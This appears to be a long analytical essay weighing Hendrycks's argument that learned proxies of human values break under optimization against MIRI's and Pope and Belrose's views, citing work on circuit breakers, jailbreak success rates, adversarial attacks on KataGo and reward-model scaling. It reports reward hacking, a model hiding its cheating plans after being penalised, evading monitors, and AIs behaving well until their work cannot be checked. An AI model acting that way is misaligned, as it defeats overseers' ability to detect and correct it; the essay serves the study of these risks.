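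The monitors would not have to be very reliable. In Greenblatt's example, they catch a dangerous query only 5% of the time, while flagging just 0.1% of all queries for people to check. If a would-be terrorist needs 100 answers, the chance of catching at least one query is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. But with 20 queries, the chance would be only 64%, and Greenblatt acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough. The calculation also assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. That would be wrong if an attacker found a way to fool all the monitors consistently, though Greenblatt hopes bans would make it hard to find one by trial and error.

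His plan seems reasonable for a company that runs its models on its own servers. As he says, it does nothing for models that anyone can download. It also doesn't apply to proxy gaming, because it works by limiting the number of attempts, and a policy in training submits a vast number of answers and learns from the score of each one.

### Why Hendrycks became more optimistic

In their 2022 post, Woodside and Hendrycks described research on robustness as progressing slowly. By 2024, Hendrycks considered robustness "much more tractable" for language models, while progress on vision remained extraordinarily slow, he wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He comments there as Dan H, an account that posts CAIS's newsletters and on which the 2022 post is described as something "we wrote". He added that a paper would be out very soon.

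This is consistent with the 2022 claim that general progress barely helps robustness. Errors may persist as models become more capable but still be removable with methods designed for that purpose. In that case, Step 4 would still be true but less worrying.

The paper was apparently *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Zou, Phan and colleagues, with Hendrycks again as last author. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but an attacker who gets past the refusal can still obtain the harmful answer. Circuit breakers are meant to stop the model from producing that answer. Zou and colleagues trained models so that their internal activity on harmful texts moved away from what it had been before, while their activity on ordinary conversations stayed the same. When a retrained model starts on a harmful answer, its processing breaks down and its output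 stops making sense.

They tested three versions of the model Mistral 7B. The numbers are attack success rates in percent, except for MT-Bench.

| Test | Ordinary safety training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, the attack R2D2 trained on | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| An attack written by another language model | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 |
| An attack on the model's internal inputs | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 |
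| Average of ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

Circuit breakers worked well against attacks not used in training, while R2D2 often did not. With Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. It is less certain how the two methods compare in their effect on MT-Bench scores, because Zou and colleagues measured 7.60 for the ordinary Mistral model, while Mazeika and colleagues had measured 6.5. R2D2 therefore lowers the score by either 1.6 points or half a point, depending on which measurement is the baseline.

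In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (July 2024) reported a 100% success rate against these models. He made a few simple changes to the attack on internal inputs, for which Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7% with Mistral and 9.6% with Llama 3. This kind of attack alters the numbers that represent words inside the model, so it requires access to the model's internals, and a user can't carry it out by typing into a chatbot. Zou and colleagues had called it unrealistically strong, and Schwinn accepted that his result might not carry over to more realistic attacks. He saw it as another example of researchers evaluating their own defenses too optimistically, a recurring problem in the field.

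A policy can only submit text, so it could not use this attack on a reward model either. But in 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks recommended studying images because attacks on them were so strong. They expected attacks to become more powerful as models became more intelligent. They wanted defenses that would survive the strongest attacks, and circuit breakers do not.

Hendrycks had defended the method before Schwinn's result came out. A critic on LessWrong gave an 80% chance that someone would find a good text-only jailbreak within three months. Hendrycks answered that even a 20% chance that nobody would find one would be an astonishing advance, and that the method holding out for more than a day would be a tremendous one. His team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week, and he said they had never claimed to have solved the problem. He also wrote that the progress was "affecting my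 priorities quite a bit".

This is a fair defense when the concern is misuse, since a jailbreak that takes a week of skilled work will deter many people. A proxy has to meet a higher standard, because optimization may continue long after a human attacker would have given up.

Zou and colleagues also note that circuit breakers only protect against outputs that are harmful in themselves, a limit that matters more for Hendrycks's original argument. Circuit breakers would not stop an attacker from making an image classifier give the wrong label, because no label is inherently harmful. The same seems to apply to a reward model, since a score of 9 out of 10 is not harmful content, even when the answer deserves a 2. The result that made Hendrycks more optimistic is therefore good news about refusal, but it has little bearing on whether a learned value function can withstand a policy optimizing against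 it.

### Does robustness improve with scale?

The game of Go provides striking evidence that it need not. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Belrose and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before every move.

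The adversary plays poor Go and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it into blunders. Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. They added a rule to prevent this and trained another adversary, which exploited a different weakness involving large circular groups of stones. Playing without search, the patched program lost all 1,048 games. Versions of KataGo trained against the attack still had the weakness.

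The attack on the Go program KataGo comes closer to Hendrycks's argument than HarmBench does. The adversary network learned to exploit KataGo's errors only because training rewarded it for winning, and when one error was fixed, it found another. However, KataGo was not updated while the adversary trained, but developers can keep updating a reward model.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a CAIS paper with Hendrycks as last author, compared the robustness of language models with their general capability. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. Ren and colleagues combined a dozen standard tests into one capability score, then checked how closely the ranking of chat models on each safety test followed their ranking on that score.

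Scores on older robustness tests, such as collections of tricky questions, mostly rose with capability, with correlations of 46% to 82%. Resistance to three sets of jailbreaks from HarmBench had correlations with capability between −28% and −43%, so more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. This may reflect differences between companies more than an effect of capability. For example, Llama 2 7B Chat was among the most robust models in HarmBench despite a low capability score, and Meta's safety training could explain its robustness. Still, the result is no evidence that capability alone makes models robust to jailbreaks.

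Ren and colleagues also found that scores on two tests of how much people like a model's answers correlated with capability, at 62% and 79%. Together, these results fit Hendrycks's forecast that better models will represent human values more fully but remain vulnerable to attack. The fit is loose because preferences between chatbot answers are a narrow part of human values.

Oddly, the same paper lists the need for proxies to withstand optimization among the "dubious" arguments for robustness research. It also applies the label to opposing arguments, such as the claim that a superintelligence would not fall for simple adversarial examples. The proxy argument could still be correct, but Ren and colleagues argue that such reasoning cannot show whether a research area is separate from general progress, and that researchers should measure this instead.

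The most systematic evidence on how model size affects robustness comes from FAR.AI. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested models ranging from under 10 million to about 14 billion parameters, mostly on text classification. Without safety training, larger models were often, but not consistently, more robust. When classifying film reviews, the smallest model in one family failed under nearly every attack, while the largest failed less than 20% of the time. When detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million.

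Two of the tasks used human preference data, so those classifiers closely resemble reward models. In the more modern of the two model families, size seemed to help somewhat in judging which answers were harmless, but not clearly in judging which were helpful. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models withstood ordinary optimization better, but size helps much less reliably under deliberate attack.

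With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, although each example took more computing power to train on. Attackers still had the advantage at every model size Howe and colleagues studied, in that attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing power. This advantage shrank as models grew, so attacking a sufficiently large model might take more computing power than defending it.

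Attackers decide how much to spend on misuse, whereas in proxy gaming the developer pays for both training the policy and defending the reward model. The developer could choose to spend more on the defense, but only the spending on the policy produces something to sell.

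## How MIRI and Pope and Belrose read the evidence

In step 1 of Hendrycks's argument, an AI's target is a learned model of human values. Two rival camps doubt that training gives an AI its target in this way. The leaders of MIRI, the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, expect superhuman AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, both machine learning researchers, put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1%. Both camps hold that a reward can shape an AI without becoming the AI's goal. MIRI concludes that a better reward would not be enough, while Pope and Belrose conclude that a flawed one may do little harm.

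### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky largely agrees with Hendrycks about what happens to a proxy under optimization pressure. His term "Goodhart's curse" combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. The optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis, is that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated, even if its estimates are right on average.

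The article *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is a losing one about 90% of the time because the highest of the five noisier estimates averages about $96. With fifty actions of each kind, the agent is almost certain to pick a losing one, and the highest estimate averages about $205, so searching more options makes the mistake more likely and the overestimate larger.

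The example works because the bad options have the noisier estimates. If the errors were equally large everywhere, picking the highest estimate would still be the best policy, much as in the earlier example of a proxy with random noise. According to the article, nobody has worked out exactly when the curse applies. An agent could protect itself by distrusting its noisiest estimates, but it would need to know which those are, and a wide search would favor actions whose noise it had misjudged.

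The article also separates what people truly value, the formal definition of value that programmers give an AI, and the AI's current estimate of what that definition implies. Learning improves only the estimate, so it doesn't correct errors in the definition. Suppose programmers define human values by reference to human brains, and the definition turns out to favor giving everyone heroin. A young AI is unsure what the definition implies, so it treats people's protests as evidence and holds back. A more advanced AI works out what the definition implies by scanning a brain, and then learns nothing more from the protests.

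This is a problem for Hendrycks's forecast that omissions will shrink as models get better at representing human values, because a better representation helps only if the AI's target refers to it.

Yudkowsky has also made a prediction close to step 4. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on adversarial examples, quotes a 2018 comment in which he expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learns, errors that a powerful intelligence could find and that more computing power alone would not remove. He thought the problem important enough to recommend giving Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, $1 billion if Goodfellow could use it productively. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed instead that adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data.

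According to the essay, some later evidence supports Christiano's view. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained image classifiers on adversarial examples, then attacked them with changes about a quarter as large as the typical difference between two photographs. The altered images also changed what people reported seeing when they looked for less than a second. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The training had apparently made the classifiers respond to images more as people do, including making some of the same mistakes.

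It is harder to see how this would work for a model of human values. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, adversarial training requires a list of allowed attacks and a supply of correct labels. A superintelligent optimizer could try almost anything, and the people supplying the labels might make exploitable errors themselves.

### Why MIRI thinks a robust proxy would not be enough

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on a target, even an exact and simple one, need not make it pursue that target. His main evidence is that natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, develop the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that many different drives would produce good performance in training and that developers cannot predict which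 of them an AI will end up with.

Beyond accidental side effects, an AI with an unrelated goal might score well in training because it understands that this is the best way to pursue that goal later. MikhailSamin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, argues that gradient descent would then improve the AI's ability to score well without changing its goal. A perfectly robust reward model would score all of that AI's actions correctly and still not detect the problem.

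Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the less sinister version on a small scale in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward was correct and the agent had not gamed it, so improving robustness would not have helped. But putting the coin in random places in about 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. The experiment supports MIRI's premise that a correct reward can leave the goal undetermined, but it also gives some reason to hope that more varied training can settle it. The fix was easy because the researchers already knew which two goals to distinguish.

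*AGI Ruin* also argues that the target itself is flawed, because human raters make systematic mistakes. An AI that perfectly learned and maximized their ratings would exploit those mistakes. Robustness has the same limit in the example of the claw hovering in front of the ball, which fooled the raters.

### Many partial defenses

Hendrycks never expected robustness to be enough by itself, so he wanted several defenses at once. For example, if five safeguards each miss a dangerous action 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, all five will miss it only 0.03% of the time.

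Yudkowsky has much less faith in incremental work. In *AGI Ruin*, he complains that most safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and avoid the lethal ones. He argues that methods tested on weak systems must then work the first time on a system capable of killing everyone. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a similar concern from Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that current alignment techniques depend on human supervision and will not scale to systems much smarter than people.

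The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a capable optimizer that needs to get past five safeguards will look for a plan that defeats all of them. *Goodhart's Curse* applies this reasoning to several proposed remedies, such as building an AI that optimizes only mildly or one that stays close to plans people have already approved. Programmers would have to define "mildly" or "close", and the definition could have a loophole.

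Yet the same article says that mild optimization could prevent serious failures if it works most of the time. This is an argument for partial defenses, which fits Hendrycks's position well. MIRI's case against partial defenses depends more on the claim that there will be only one chance. Pan and colleagues observed sudden drops in true reward in larger networks, which is some evidence that tests on weaker systems can be falsely reassuring. But the drops do not show that a first serious failure would leave no chance to try again.

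### Pope and Belrose's case for optimism

In 2023, Pope published a long, claim-by-claim reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had used ice cream to illustrate how training goes wrong: evolution shaped people to want the foods their ancestors ate, but they ended up wanting a food that had not existed before. Pope thinks the comparison is mistaken because evolution could adjust only the genes that set up the brain's learning process and innate rewards, not what each person went on to learn. Developers, by contrast, directly adjust what an AI has learned, using data full of examples of human values.

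Pope says that people like ice cream because they ate it and their brains rewarded them for it. He therefore advises developers not to reward AIs for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward. Much of Hendrycks's argument still applies in that case, because a policy that finds an error in its reward model is rewarded for a bad action, and training then makes that action more likely.

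Pope and Belrose's essay, *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), places more emphasis on developers' access to the network. Developers can read and change every weight, and they can repeat an experiment as often as they like with the AI's memory reset, which nobody can do with a human brain. In a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Pope and Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning murder, gradient descent would detect this and repurpose the circuitry behind the plan for something more useful.

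Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change affects the training score. A plan that wastes capacity or leads to worse answers should therefore tend to disappear, but one that helps the AI score well could survive. The OpenAI experiment is a reason for caution. When developers penalized the model for writing down its plans to cheat, it stopped writing them down but continued to cheat, which still earned a reward.

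Soares replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that developers could form theories and run simulations, but the real test would come when an AI saw a chance to subvert humanity. If the theory failed then, he argued, they could not retrain the system and try again. Pope answered that Soares had misunderstood the essay's description of AIs as "white boxes". In the comments on Byrnes's post, Belrose said that her and Pope's argument relies on white-box optimization, meaning direct changes to the network. She rejected Byrnes's objection that the essay applied only to systems like today's language models.

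Another commenter there questioned the essay's expectation that each generation of controllable AIs could help control the next. This would work if each generation could give the next one the right aims, but might not if people could only monitor the new AIs well enough to prevent disaster, because the AIs could behave well until their work became too hard to check.

Pope also disputes the analogy with computer security, which is close to the center of Hendrycks's argument. A defense that blocks 99% of attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers learn to get around it. Pope argues that a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time doesn't deteriorate like that, because gradient descent isn't an adversary adapting to defeat it. Pope adds that nobody's values are perfectly robust, since torture or starvation could make a good person act badly. But good people try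 to avoid such situations, and an AI with good values could too.

This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker answer to Hendrycks's point that a policy can have adversarial effects without a hostile purpose. Gao and colleagues' policies were not trying to defeat the reward model, and the gold reward still fell. Belrose herself co-wrote the paper on attacking the Go program KataGo, in which the researchers blocked one weakness and then found a second through training.

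*AI Is Easy to Control* even treats jailbreaks, one kind of vulnerability, as useful. It calls them "an AI control method" because people use them to change what an AI does. According to critics, Pope goes further and says that robustness would make AIs harder to correct. Developers who can edit the weights directly, as the same essay emphasizes, should rarely need a jailbreak, so this would be a serious drawback only if there were no other way to stop an AI with bad goals.

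### Do the many possible bad goals make one likely?

In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) challenge the inference that because many goals would do well in training, training will probably produce a bad one. They are responding to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of this argument, but their objection is also relevant to MIRI's.

They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment, a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition learned to add numbers it had not seen. The number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions give wrong answers to other sums. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Such networks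 exist close to networks that generalize well, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

This rebuts an argument that only counts possible goals, but it doesn't show which goals training favors, especially in situations unlike any in the training data. In the coin experiment, training favored the wrong goal.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal separate from its behavior. They prefer to think of an AI as a collection of habits that different situations bring out, which people may describe as a goal. To show how little an internal objective might matter, they imagine a hospital planning system. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect that, given enough proposals, the system would pick something like endlessly cleaning the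 operating room instead of operating. They do not expect it to blackmail the hospital's administrator, because blackmail is not what the classifier learned to score as safe.

The example has some force against MIRI's argument, since hard optimization of this classifier produces nonsense instead of a takeover. But it supports Hendrycks's main point, because the classifier is a learned proxy and the search finds its errors, so the patient never gets an operation. Adam Gleave had expected much the same result from exploited reward models in his exchange with Ryan Greenblatt.

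### Sampling a face and maximizing a face detector

Yudkowsky warned that leaving a single thing out of a description of human values could be disastrous. For example, an AI that valued experience but had no counterpart to boredom might repeat its favorite experience forever. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, replied that a programmer writing rules for drawing a face might forget the nostrils, but image models learn from photographs and produce realistic faces with nothing missing. She suggested that AI might learn human values just as completely.

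Soares was not reassured, and said he would be interested once the image that an AI rated most face-like also looked human. The two were describing different operations. An image generator produces a typical example of what it has learned, while adjusting an image to maximize a face detector's score may produce a nightmarish pattern. Even a generator's most probable face looks ordinary, so the problem comes specifically from maximizing the detector's score.

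Modern AI training lies between the two. A language model that has only learned to predict text behaves like the face generator. Picking the best of many outputs moves it toward the detector, and so does reinforcement learning. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With such a penalty, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to:

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(score/β)

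Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose ordinary answers score 2, and one answer in a million exploits an error in the reward model and scores 5. If β is 1, the trained policy gives the exploit about once in 50,000 answers, and if β is 0.5, about once in 2,500. If β is 0.2, the exploit makes up 77% of its answers. The reward model has the same error in all three cases, and only the optimization pressure changes.

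Pope and Belrose are therefore right that a system can use a flawed classifier safely if it stays close to what it learned from human examples. They describe the classifier in the hospital as adjusting the language model's expectations, which is the same kind of adjustment as in the formula. But a developer who wants a better proof or a faster program than people have written has to move away from typical human work. Recent models game unit tests, which suggests that commercial training already moves far enough away to cause trouble.

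Grace's example is still good evidence about omissions, which Hendrycks also expects to shrink. But it provides little evidence about whether a learned model of human values could withstand a search for its errors.

### How trained values generalize

Pope and Belrose also argue in *AI Is Easy to Control* that human values are easy to learn. They argue that these values cannot be very complex, because nearly everyone in a society shares them and children pick them up within a few years. They think an AI that learned morality before it became powerful would want to help people keep it moral as its power grew.

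MikhailSamin agrees that a capable AI will understand human values, but denies that it will therefore care about them. MikhailSamin also doubts that early good behavior would last, because as training makes a network more capable, gradient descent may install new ways of solving problems, and it does not select for preserving the aims of the old ones.

The network that learned to add is the kind of result Pope and Belrose rely on, because it learned a general rule from a few examples. But addition is a narrow skill, and they explicitly leave open which habits will prevail when an AI faces unfamiliar situations.

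Under MIRI's framing, an AI's good behavior in training will be a poor guide to what it does when it has real power. The coin game fits that prediction, although a little variety in training removed most of the error. Neither the game-playing agent nor the network that learned to add had any chance to take over, so MIRI could accept both results without changing its forecast.

Neither experiment tests Hendrycks's argument, because the training signal was correct in both and left no errors for an optimizer to exploit.

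An experiment to distinguish the three views would have to put more pressure on the model. Researchers could first train a model to behave well in many varied situations, then train it hard on tasks that reward cheating. Pope and Belrose should expect the good values to survive if the later training rarely rewards bad actions. Hendrycks should expect the outcome to depend heavily on how easily the model can exploit its reward. MIRI would expect good behavior under both conditions to provide little evidence about a system that could escape human control.
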